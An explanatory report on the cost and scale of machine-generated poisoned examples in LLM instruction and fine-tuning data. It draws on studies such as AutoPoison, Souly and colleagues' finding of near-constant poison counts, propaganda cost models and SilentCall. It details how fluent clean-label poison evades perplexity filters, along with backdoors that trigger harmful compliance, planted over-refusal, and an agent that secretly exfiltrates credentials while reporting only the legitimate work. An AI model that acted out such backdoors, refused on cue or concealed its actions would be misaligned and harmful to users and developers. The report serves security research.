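# The cost and scale of machine-generated poison in instruction and fine-tuning data

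## What poisoned training data is and what an attacker has to pay for

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first known case dates from 2006, when researchers used the method against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters came two years later, and attacks on image classifiers after that. The examples planted to attack a language model are text, which attackers once had to write by hand but can now generate with another language model. How much cheaper this makes an attack depends on the attacker's other expenses, which in turn depend on how developers train these models and where they get their data.

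### Training and its data

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The model starts with random parameters and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text that developers collect largely from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, so they trained their largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens.

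A model that has only been pretrained continues text fluently but follows requests badly. Developers correct this with fine-tuning, which means any further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term just as broadly, to include methods that update every parameter, methods that use less compute by training only a small add-on, and training on human feedback.

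Instruction tuning is the kind of fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model trains on pairs of instructions and responses, and learns to respond in a similar way to new instructions. This can work with very little data. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) points to good results from roughly 10,000 conversations. Many later datasets are far larger. The open GigaChat model, built for Russian, used about 250,000 items after pretraining, according to *GigaChat Family* (2025). *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) lists the contents of Tülu 3, a public mixture of 939,344 items. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon training recipe that used 9.01 million.

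Some of these examples come from paid staff, such as the professional AI trainers who annotated all of GigaChat's fine-tuning dialogues. Other developers buy data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could in principle infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that few researchers have studied how feasible that is. Crowd projects take contributions from volunteers, who can sometimes sign up anonymously. Web pages also supply material. One of the human preference datasets that Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used for training in *Human or Synthetic?* came from existing Reddit data.

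Much of the rest comes from public repositories, where a good deal of the text was generated by other models. Every prompt and response in Amazon's 9.01 million examples came from 17 public datasets, which the team used as released, and several of those already contained text from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Public datasets also reuse each other's examples. The Tülu 3 mixture includes material from datasets such as FLAN v2, No Robots and OpenAssistant, so anyone who trains on it inherits whatever was in that material. Amazon's team repaired or dropped badly formatted records, capped their length, and removed 4,187 examples that overlapped, or might have overlapped, with test questions. A fluent planted example would probably pass all of these checks.

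The large developers describe their sources in general terms. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, material from users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. Apple (2026) gives a similar list. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) points out that most datasets for this later stage of training are proprietary and the public can't examine them. Outside researchers therefore mostly study the public ones.

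### The parts of an attack

A poisoned example is a training example that someone plants to change how the trained model behaves. As a harmless illustration, a burger chain that wants assistants to keep mentioning it could add question-and-answer pairs to a public dataset. In one pair, a parent asks for birthday party ideas and the response offers several sensible ones, including a table at the chain. A developer who trains on enough such pairs gets an assistant that brings up the chain when people ask about parties, and perhaps about other things. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* tested much the same idea with a real fast-food brand.

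A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. An assistant that recommended the burger chain only to users who mentioned children would have a backdoor. Li and colleagues found triggers in the literature ranging from single tokens to long templates, topics and changes of language, and they advise treating a trigger as a conditional pattern instead of a fixed string. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent.

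The birthday answer is also a clean-label poison. Its response is fluent and fits the instruction, so a reader sees nothing wrong. The term comes from work on classifiers, where it describes attacks in which the attacker can submit examples but cannot give them false labels. In instruction tuning, the response takes the place of the label. NIST says that clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels. It bases this mostly on studies of image classifiers, so the number of extra examples needed may differ for text.

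When a language model writes the poisoned examples, researchers call it the oracle to distinguish it from the model later trained on them. The oracle may be a commercial service, which can refuse the request, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the trained model shows the planted behaviour. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define it as the average score across test cases, with each case scored from 0 for failure to 1 for success. In the burger chain example, an answer would score 1 if it named the chain at least once.

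The studies use different tests, so their percentages are hard to compare. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues counted how often a model switched from English to German. In another, they measured how close the output came to gibberish, which they did not express as a percentage. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model gave a higher probability to sentences favouring one company than to the same sentences with a rival's name swapped in. A model's probabilities can shift in this way even if it never states the opinion to a user unprompted.

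Fendley and colleagues found that some authors call poison "stealthy" when it is hard to detect, while others use the word for poison that makes up a small part of the data. Some also count tampering with the training procedure as poisoning, but this report uses "poisoning" only for planted data.

### Poison count and poisoning rate

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in a training set, and the poisoning rate is their share of the whole set. One hundred poisoned examples are 10% of a dataset of 1,000 but 0.1% of a dataset of 100,000.

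Some researchers calculate the rate from tokens instead of examples. Examples of general tool use made up 39.6% of Amazon's dataset by number but only 14.2% of the tokens the model learned to produce. Mathematics made up 12.7% by number and 29.4% by tokens, because its worked solutions are long. A hundred examples could therefore give quite different rates depending on their length and the unit used.

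The cost of an attack depends on whether success requires a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the dataset. Suppose, for illustration, that a behaviour took hold only when 1% of the examples were poisoned. An attacker would need 100 of them in a set of 10,000 conversations, about 9,400 in one the size of Tülu 3, and about 90,000 in one the size of Amazon's. Developers would then make attacks harder simply by enlarging their datasets. Volume would be the attacker's main obstacle, so a machine that could write convincing examples very cheaply would be a serious help.

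If 100 examples were enough whatever the size of the dataset, the work would stay the same as datasets grew, and a larger dataset with more contributors would offer more places to slip the examples in. Spot checks would also get weaker. A reviewer who reads 100 random examples from the set of 1,000 should expect to find about ten poisoned ones, but a reviewer who reads 100 from the set of 100,000 has roughly a one in ten chance of finding any. Automatic writing would help less, because a patient person could write 100 examples unaided. Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that the number needed is nearly constant, at least for the backdoors they tried.

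### What the attacker pays for

The obvious expense is writing the examples, but the attacker must also place them where a developer will collect them, such as on a web page, in a volunteer project or in a public repository. Some will never reach training because a crawler misses them, a filter rejects them or a maintainer deletes them, so the attacker must place enough that those that remain can change the model. The attacker also risks being caught, which can mean a closed account, a withdrawn dataset or worse.

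Graf and colleagues estimate an inclusion probability, the chance that text planted on the web ends up in a finished training corpus. They multiply the chances that a page accepts text from outsiders, that the text survives crawling and extraction, and that it then passes the developer's filters. To get *n* poisoned pages into the corpus at an inclusion probability of *p*, an attacker must attempt *n*/*p* pages. If one attempt in ten survived, 100 poisoned pages would take 1,000 attempts, and someone could notice any of them.

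Automation directly lowers only the cost of writing. Prices for ordinary, unpoisoned data suggest that this saving is large. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human-made preference example, in which a person picks the better of two answers, at about $1.30. Their machine-made examples, written and judged by open-weight models, cost one to two cents each. The human figure is a rough estimate that covers only wages. They divided the reported cost of an earlier project, at least $60,000, by its number of examples and took the low end of the result. Still, the gap is around a hundredfold, so it would remain large even if the estimate were well off.

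A language model makes poisoned text cheaper to write, but that does not in itself open an account on a volunteer project, loosen a developer's filters or reduce the number of examples needed to produce a given behaviour. It might help indirectly, since fluent, varied text may look less suspicious and cheap text lets an attacker produce extra examples to make up for those that are lost. These indirect effects need separate evidence.

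Some attacks required little writing. Graf and colleagues wrote their poison by hand, with 60 short prompts and completions for each of three pairs of rival companies, and then repeated a selection of them through the training data. Souly and colleagues drew random tokens for their gibberish backdoor. An oracle is most useful to an attacker who needs many different examples, all good enough to get past a reader.

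### What each kind of evidence can show

Training experiments are most informative about how many poisoned examples are enough, because researchers add the poison themselves and can vary the exact count while holding the rest of the dataset fixed. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch this way. Because the researchers add the poison directly, these experiments don't test whether an attacker could get it into a dataset and past the filters. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, since they never tested whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training later.

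Measurements of the web cover the stages that training experiments skip. Graf and colleagues took saved copies of pages from a real web crawl, replaced existing comments with planted text, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools of an openly documented dataset. Companies' private filters may remove more or less poison than these tools do. To avoid harming anyone, the team posted nothing live, so moderators had no chance to delete comments or ban accounts.

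Case reports can show that someone got poisoned data into circulation, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. An attack that nobody notices produces no report, and outsiders cannot search proprietary datasets for signs of one.

Cost models combine these quantities in a simple formula, *n*/*p*, which gives the number of attempts an attacker needs. The result is only as accurate as the inputs. If the true inclusion probability is a tenth of the estimate, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. The formula also leaves out the cost of each attempt and the risk of being caught.

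Tests of defences usually don't measure the attacker's costs. BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of defences for image classifiers, scores each defence by how much attack success remains afterwards and how much ordinary accuracy the model loses. Neither score measures how many more poisoned examples an attacker would need to beat the defence. The accuracy loss doesn't necessarily come from removing poison, either. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied eight defences to models with almost no poison in their training data and no working backdoor. Seven of them reduced accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth wrecked the model.

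## Studies in which a language model wrote the poison: quality, labour and price

In 2023 two research teams used a chatbot to write poisoned examples. They mainly wanted to know whether the text would be good enough to get past someone inspecting the dataset and to change the model trained on it. Most of the published prices come from research on propaganda or ordinary training data, so they give only a rough idea of what an attacker would save.

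### AutoPoison

AutoPoison, Shu and colleagues' method in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, starts with an ordinary instruction and response. The attacker adds a request to the instruction, such as to mention a brand, and sends both to an oracle model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacker then stores the oracle's response with the original instruction, without the added request, so anyone reading the dataset sees a normal question with a fluent answer.

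The team planted two behaviours in separate experiments. In one, the model was to mention a fast-food brand. In the other, called over-refusal, it was to decline harmless requests and give a plausible reason. The training data was a public set of 52,000 instructions with responses by GPT-4. The team randomly selected 5,200 examples as candidates for poisoning and poisoned 1% to 10% of the full set, or about 520 to 5,200 examples. The models came from OPT, Meta's open-weight family, and had 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The team tested them on 15,011 human-written examples from a different dataset, so the behaviour had to carry over to unfamiliar kinds of question.

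Shu and colleagues did not individually write the comparison examples they call hand-crafted. For the brand, they inserted a fixed phrase at a random point in each original response. For refusals, they answered every instruction with the same stock sentence. A short script could do either job. The experiment therefore compares an oracle model with a crude edit, and does not show how the oracle compares with a careful human writer.

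The team measured the quality of the text across all 5,200 candidates:

| Measure | Original responses | Brand, phrase inserted | Brand, oracle | Refusal, stock sentence | Refusal, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is more predictable) | 3.90 | 7.38 | 4.86 | 8.32 | 3.68 |
| Coherence (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| MAUVE (higher is closer to the originals) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.34 |

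Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, in this case Vicuna-7B. The model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability. A score of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice between four equally likely tokens. Fluent, ordinary prose scores low, and inserting a phrase where it makes no sense raises the score.

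By this measure the oracle did much better than the crude edits, and its refusals were even more predictable than the original responses. Shu and colleagues expected something like this, since language models tend to assign high probability to text from other language models. They also thought this would help the attacker in training, because a model needs little adjustment to produce text it already rates as probable.

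The inserted brand phrase scored better than the oracle's responses on coherence, which compares a response's meaning with its instruction's. The insertion changed only a few words of a response that was already good, while the oracle wrote a new response around a brand that often had nothing to do with the question. The insertion also stayed closer to the original responses on MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are. For refusals, the oracle scored better on all three measures, because a single stock sentence has almost no connection with the thousands of different instructions it answers.

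The difference also showed in the trained models. Those trained on AutoPoison's data mentioned the brand more often than those trained on data with the inserted phrase. For refusals, the team counted only those that gave a reason, as judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding more stock refusals to the training data lowered that count because the models learned to repeat a refusal without a reason. Models trained on the oracle's refusals made up new reasons to suit new questions.

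### Why fluent poison is hard to filter

A developer can calculate the perplexity of every training example and drop those above a threshold. This filter catches odd-looking text, such as poison made of random tokens or misplaced phrases, but it is much less effective against fluent poison.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a related problem, hostile instructions hidden in material such as emails, which a model reads while working for a user. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against attacks made of unreadable token strings but poorly against attacks in readable language. A strict threshold also risks removing legitimate code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity.

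*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a test closer to instruction data, with 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples of worked reasoning. A perplexity threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, so the filter did no better than deleting examples at random. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) also lists perplexity filtering among the defences that failed to catch the biased examples planted in its experiments.

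GPT-4 had written the clean responses in AutoPoison's dataset, so the machine-written poison sat among similar text. Other attackers might lack this advantage. In a dataset written by people, unusually smooth responses might stand out, and a filter could look for suspiciously low scores as well as high ones.

### When better writing reduces the number of examples

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) shows the labour saved more clearly. The researchers used writing styles as triggers to attack text classifiers, which sort text into categories such as positive and negative reviews. An earlier method required the attacker to collect text in the chosen style and train a separate model to imitate it. The researchers avoided both steps by asking GPT-3.5 to rewrite text in each style. They tried 14 styles, compared with five in the earlier work.

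The rewritten text also worked better. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 69 of 6,920 movie-review examples, the new attack succeeded in 92% of test cases with biblical prose as the trigger, compared with 19% for the earlier method in the same style. Across four datasets, the new poison at 1% matched or beat the older kinds at 5%. A better model for writing the poison can therefore reduce the number of poisoned examples needed as well as the effort per example, at least for classifiers. The gain depended heavily on the style, and with imitation tweets, success rose only from 12% to 26%.

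The team still edited its poison by hand to match the odd spacing and capitalisation of the movie-review data. To check that readers would agree with the labels, it first hired crowdworkers, whose answers barely beat chance even on the original reviews. It then hired five computer science graduate students, who each labelled 600 examples. An attacker could skip this check but would be less sure that the poison looked correctly labelled.

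### Published costs of human and machine writing

Shu and colleagues describe AutoPoison as cheap, but their experiments test quality rather than price. In a 2025 Nature Medicine article, Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write medical misinformation and mixed it into pretraining data. Generating 2,000 false articles about vaccines cost US$5. The articles replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, and harmful content in the trained model's output rose by 4.8%.

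They estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That estimate assumes a constant poisoning rate, so it is too high if success depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, as Souly and colleagues found for their backdoors. However, this attack planted a general tendency to repeat false medical claims, which may not behave like a backdoor.

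Neither amount shows what a person would have charged for the same work. The most detailed comparison of human and machine costs concerns propaganda. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations to estimate that writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 social media posts in that time. By that estimate, a human-written post cost between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents. A machine-written post of about 40 tokens cost roughly one cent, a broad estimate that allows for the higher cost of running a model on one's own equipment.

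The gap narrows once somebody has to read the output. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had already outlined a simple comparison between human authors and machine text with human review, and Musser developed the idea into a fuller model. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *a* the speed-up from reviewing drafts instead of writing, *c* the computing cost of a draft, and *u* the share of drafts that are usable. The cost of a usable post is then:

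(*w*/(*aL*) + *c*) / *u*

A post written by hand costs *w*/*L*, where *w* is the writer's hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts written per hour. Musser assumed that people review drafts two to ten times as fast as they write, and ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values. On average, using a language model saved money once 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). When 75% were usable, it cut the cost of writing by about two thirds.

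Most of the remaining cost is wages. The middle values of Musser's ranges are a wage of $5.47 an hour, 15 posts an hour, a sixfold speed-up and one cent of computing per draft. At those values, each usable post costs about 9.4 cents if three quarters of the drafts are usable. It would still cost about 8.1 cents if computing were free.

Propaganda posts are an imperfect stand-in for poisoned training examples. A poisoned response has to fit its instruction and may run to several hundred words, so it takes longer to write and check. An attacker who needs convincing medical or programming answers would also have to pay writers more than the wages Musser used. A machine might therefore save more per example, but those answers also need a more expensive reviewer.

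### The falling price of model output

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the poison in AutoPoison, cost $2.00 per million tokens in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost $0.07 by October 2024. It also found that, across six tests, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The fastest falls came in the most recent year of its data, so they may not last.

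Other estimates vary with the method and the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that prices in the cheapest tier of models halved every 1.10 years.

Prices fell sharply again in 2026. OpenAI launched a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June at $6 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced a cut to $1.20 on July 30. Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, launched in September at $0.50, according to Woolf's timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). Google, however, planned to double the price of two Gemini 4 models to $20 per million output tokens on December 1, 2026,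 according to oaoage's Japanese list of price changes, *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）*.

These price changes matter little to someone deciding whether to generate text or write it by hand. An ordinary answer of 300 tokens costs 0.06 cents at $2.00 per million tokens and about 0.015 cents at $0.50, both far less than the cost of having a person read it once. Lower prices have more effect on how much text an attacker can afford to discard. Generating several drafts of each example and using a second model to choose between them now costs very little.

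### What the prices leave out

Shu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the oracle's responses may not carry the planted behaviour as intended, and suggest filtering them out. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) automated such a step in *PoisonForge*, at a cost they call negligible compared with that of training. One model wrote each response and another scored how natural it looked, with up to three attempts allowed.

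If a second model does the checking, much of the labour in Musser's calculation disappears, but how well this works depends on the planted behaviour. Software can easily confirm that a response contains a certain name and has the right length. It is harder to confirm that a false medical claim is wrong in the intended way and believable to a doctor. A model that makes mistakes in medicine may miss the same mistakes when it checks, so an attacker may still need an expert to check such material.

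Testing the poison costs more than generating it, because an attacker has to train a model on a batch to find out whether it works. The experiments in *Winter Soldier* (2025) took 2,000 GPU hours, with 128 hours for training a model of 1.4 billion parameters. The paper's method needs a cleanly trained model before it can calculate adjustments to the poison's tokens. Those totals are a poor guide to an attacker's bill, because researchers repeat runs to compare settings and the experiments involved pretraining, which takes much more computing than fine-tuning a small model. An attacker could also skip the test and hope that results on public models carry over to the target.

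The price of tokens doesn't include the attacker's skill, which is harder to price. Shu et al. made their over-refusal attack more effective by giving the oracle model a more carefully designed request, and You et al. strengthened their own attack by training a clean classifier and using it to select the most potent examples. Musser also doubts that propagandists always choose the cheapest method. Musser points out that faked images and videos remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, and ease of use may have mattered more than capability.

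### When writing is the main cost

For some attacks, writing the poison by hand would not be a large expense. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few, but the successful attacks needed only hundreds. Chaudhari and colleagues needed just 25 poisoned examples to make a model give biased responses 69.4% of the time on the targeted task. One person could write 25 examples in a day or two, and a few hundred short ones in a few weeks. A language model would save that time, but the attacker would still have to get the examples into a dataset unnoticed. Musser makes a similar point about propaganda, where maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

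Automation matters more when the examples have to differ from one another. Models trained on AutoPoison's refusals learned to invent reasons for refusing because each refusal was tailored to its question, and writing thousands of those by hand would be tedious. Varied examples are also harder to detect. Propagandists often paste the same text repeatedly to save time, and Musser notes that investigators have identified campaigns by this repetition, as well as by stilted phrasing and badly translated idioms. A language model can avoid repetition and clumsy wording at almost no extra cost. It also lets attackers write passably in languages they speak badly and on subjects they barely know, although they may then be unable to judge the result.

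Using an oracle saves the most when an attack needs a lot of text. AutoPoison's highest poisoning rate required 5,200 responses, which would take one writer months but is routine for an oracle. An oracle can just as easily supply the extra examples an attacker needs when most planted text never reaches training.

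## Experiments that vary poisoned and clean data separately

An attacker gains most from generating poison by machine if the number of poisoned examples has to grow with the dataset. Most early experiments could not show whether it must, because they kept the dataset the same size. When Shu and colleagues raised AutoPoison's poisoning rate from 1% to 10%, the number of poisoned examples also rose, from 520 to 5,200, so either change could explain the results. Several teams have since varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately.

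### Poisoned documents in pretraining

Souly and colleagues trained their 72 models at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their usual amount, to test the effect of clean text separately from model size. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each of these eight set-ups, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

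Each poisoned document began with a passage from an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team chose this behaviour because it can be measured during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can't be measured until a model has learned to refuse. The researchers scored each model by comparing the perplexity of its continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

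The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack had required the same share of training text at every size, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 poisoned documents.

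Larger models also learn more from each example, which could hide a dilution effect. The runs with half and double the text are evidence against this, because the amount of clean text made little difference in those runs either.

The three poison counts are too far apart to rule out an increase with model size, though. If the number of documents required rose from 110 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, the attacks would still have failed at 100 and succeeded at 250. The training curves provide some evidence against such an increase, because in the runs with 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of them.

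To test more conditions with less compute, the team resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. This time the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many examples in a batch were poisoned and how often poisoned batches appeared. (A batch is the group of examples used for one update of the model.) The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. At lower rates, the model reached a given number later, after seeing more clean text.

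When batches were densely poisoned, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so packing many poisoned examples into one update wastes some of them. They expect real poison to be spread too thinly for this to matter.

Another test inserted fully poisoned batches into Pythia's original training after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches. Four poisoned batches gave a high success rate at all three points, so earlier training on clean text offered no protection. Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, many more than the 250 documents in the main experiment. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore constant only within a given set-up.

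### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta that refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when the trigger was present. The training data combined ordinary instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests containing the trigger, paired with compliant answers. The team varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, ran each setting five times and reported the median. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, and the hundredfold increase in clean data had little effect.

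One of these models, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It behaved normally in every test without the trigger and in 93% of tests with a similar but incorrect phrase.

The team repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Poisoning that model took more poisoned examples than poisoning Llama did. The team could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish the service's training method.

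They also planted the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and this experiment gives the clearest counts. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every size. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Most results for the largest dataset come from a single run because it was expensive to train on.

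The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, made more difference than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The developer usually chooses the learning rate, so an attacker would not know in advance how many poisoned examples the attack would need.

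The researchers also searched by computer for a simple formula that fitted their results. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, with *n* examples in the dataset and *k* of them poisoned, it was:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/*n*, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which moves the success rate closer to 1. Solving for *k* shows that the required number of poisoned examples grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required number by only about five.

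The formula predicts the trend better than the numbers. It predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 in the experiment, perhaps because the published constants are rounded. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data. Their formula for Pythia doesn't include the size of the dataset.

### What these experiments leave open

The results above come from poison scattered evenly through the dataset. When the team put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor, and almost none of it remained after 100,000 clean examples. Poison placed at the end worked well only with about 100 or more poisoned examples, and this late poison largely stopped working when the learning rate fell towards zero during training, as it does in many training recipes. Developers usually shuffle their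 data, which spreads the poison evenly and so favours the attacker.

Another limitation is that the experiments on harmful requests don't show what happens when the number of refusals in the clean data changes and the poison count stays the same. For every poisoned example, the team added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so the two counts rose together. The hundredfold growth in clean data came from ordinary instructions. The refusals are the clean examples that most directly teach a model to behave well when the trigger is absent.

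The planted behaviours were also simple. Producing gibberish, switching language and complying with a request are all easy to learn and measure. Souly and colleagues did not test backdoors that make an AI agent take harmful actions, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

The researchers ran only a small substitute for realistic safety training, in which they trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. However, the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted and chose examples that opposed it. Earlier studies they cite disagree about whether backdoors survive more realistic training.

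### Later tests with smaller ranges

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a kind of behaviour that the earlier experiments had left out. They fine-tuned agents that complete software tasks by running commands. When a particular cue was present, the agent was to run one extra command that sent the user's credentials to an outsider, and to mention only the legitimate work in its reply. The team also built a monitor to catch such commands. They assumed that the attacker trains and publishes the model, and so controls all the training data and doesn't need to hide poisoned examples from anyone.

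The threshold experiment consisted of 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked in at least 90% of tests, and 63 runs met that standard. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met it, even when poison made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

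Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The failures below 750 poisoned examples support this, but the rest of the evidence is weaker. When they sorted the runs by share, success rose from 0 of 18 runs in the lowest range to 4 of 4 in the highest. The main exception was that success dipped from 22 of 48 runs in the 25–35% range to 6 of 17 in the 35–45% range, which could easily be chance. They also trained every model for two passes through its data, so runs with more clean examples got more updates, which makes the effect of the clean data harder to isolate.

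Results near the threshold depended heavily on chance. Four runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in random seed, but their attack success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. A study that trained one model per setting could have reported any of these rates.

The number of clean examples had a clearer effect on whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors stayed inactive on at least 98% of requests without the cue, compared with 7 of 27 when the poisoned examples were in the majority. With the smallest clean set, the typical poisoned model ran the harmful command on 94% of requests without the cue, which any user watching its commands would soon notice.

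In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker who contributes to a shared dataset to recover other people's contributions. The planted examples teach the model to write a question when asked for one on a given topic. After training, the attacker makes many such requests, and some of the output closely matches questions that other contributors wrote.

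The team held the poison at 100 examples and increased the dataset from 2,500 to 10,000. The attack recovered the following shares of the training questions almost word for word:

| Model and data | 2,500 examples | 5,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, no poison | 1.12% | 1.84% | 0.90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, 100 poisoned | 6.79% | 6.48% | 7.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and code, no poison | 1.80% | 1.90% | 0.56% |
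| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and code, 100 poisoned | 5.96% | 6.07% | 6.34% |

These are shares of a growing dataset, so a flat percentage means that the attacker recovered about four times as many questions from the largest dataset as from the smallest. The poison did not become less effective as the data grew, at least for these two pairings of model and data. But the result depends on what the developer trains the model to predict. These models learned to predict the instructions as well as the responses. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict only the responses, as many developers do, poison raised the recovery rate only from 1.19% to 1.70%.

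The experiments cover very different ranges:

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Range of data | Growth | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 12 to 260 billion tokens | About 22-fold | 250 worked, 100 failed |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch to German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 100-fold | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden command | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | Fourfold | None worked below 750 |
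| Furukawa and Oprea | Revealing training questions | 2,500 to 10,000 examples | Fourfold | Fixed at 100 |

A fourfold range of dataset sizes can rule out that the number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to the dataset, but it could easily miss slower growth. The largest fine-tuning set here is about a ninth the size of Tülu 3 and a ninetieth the size of Amazon's dataset, so applying the constant count to those datasets is an extrapolation. The slow growth over the hundredfold range makes that extrapolation plausible.

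### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

All these teams expected clean data either to weaken the poison or to make no difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data made the backdoor stronger. The title refers to homeopathy's false claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

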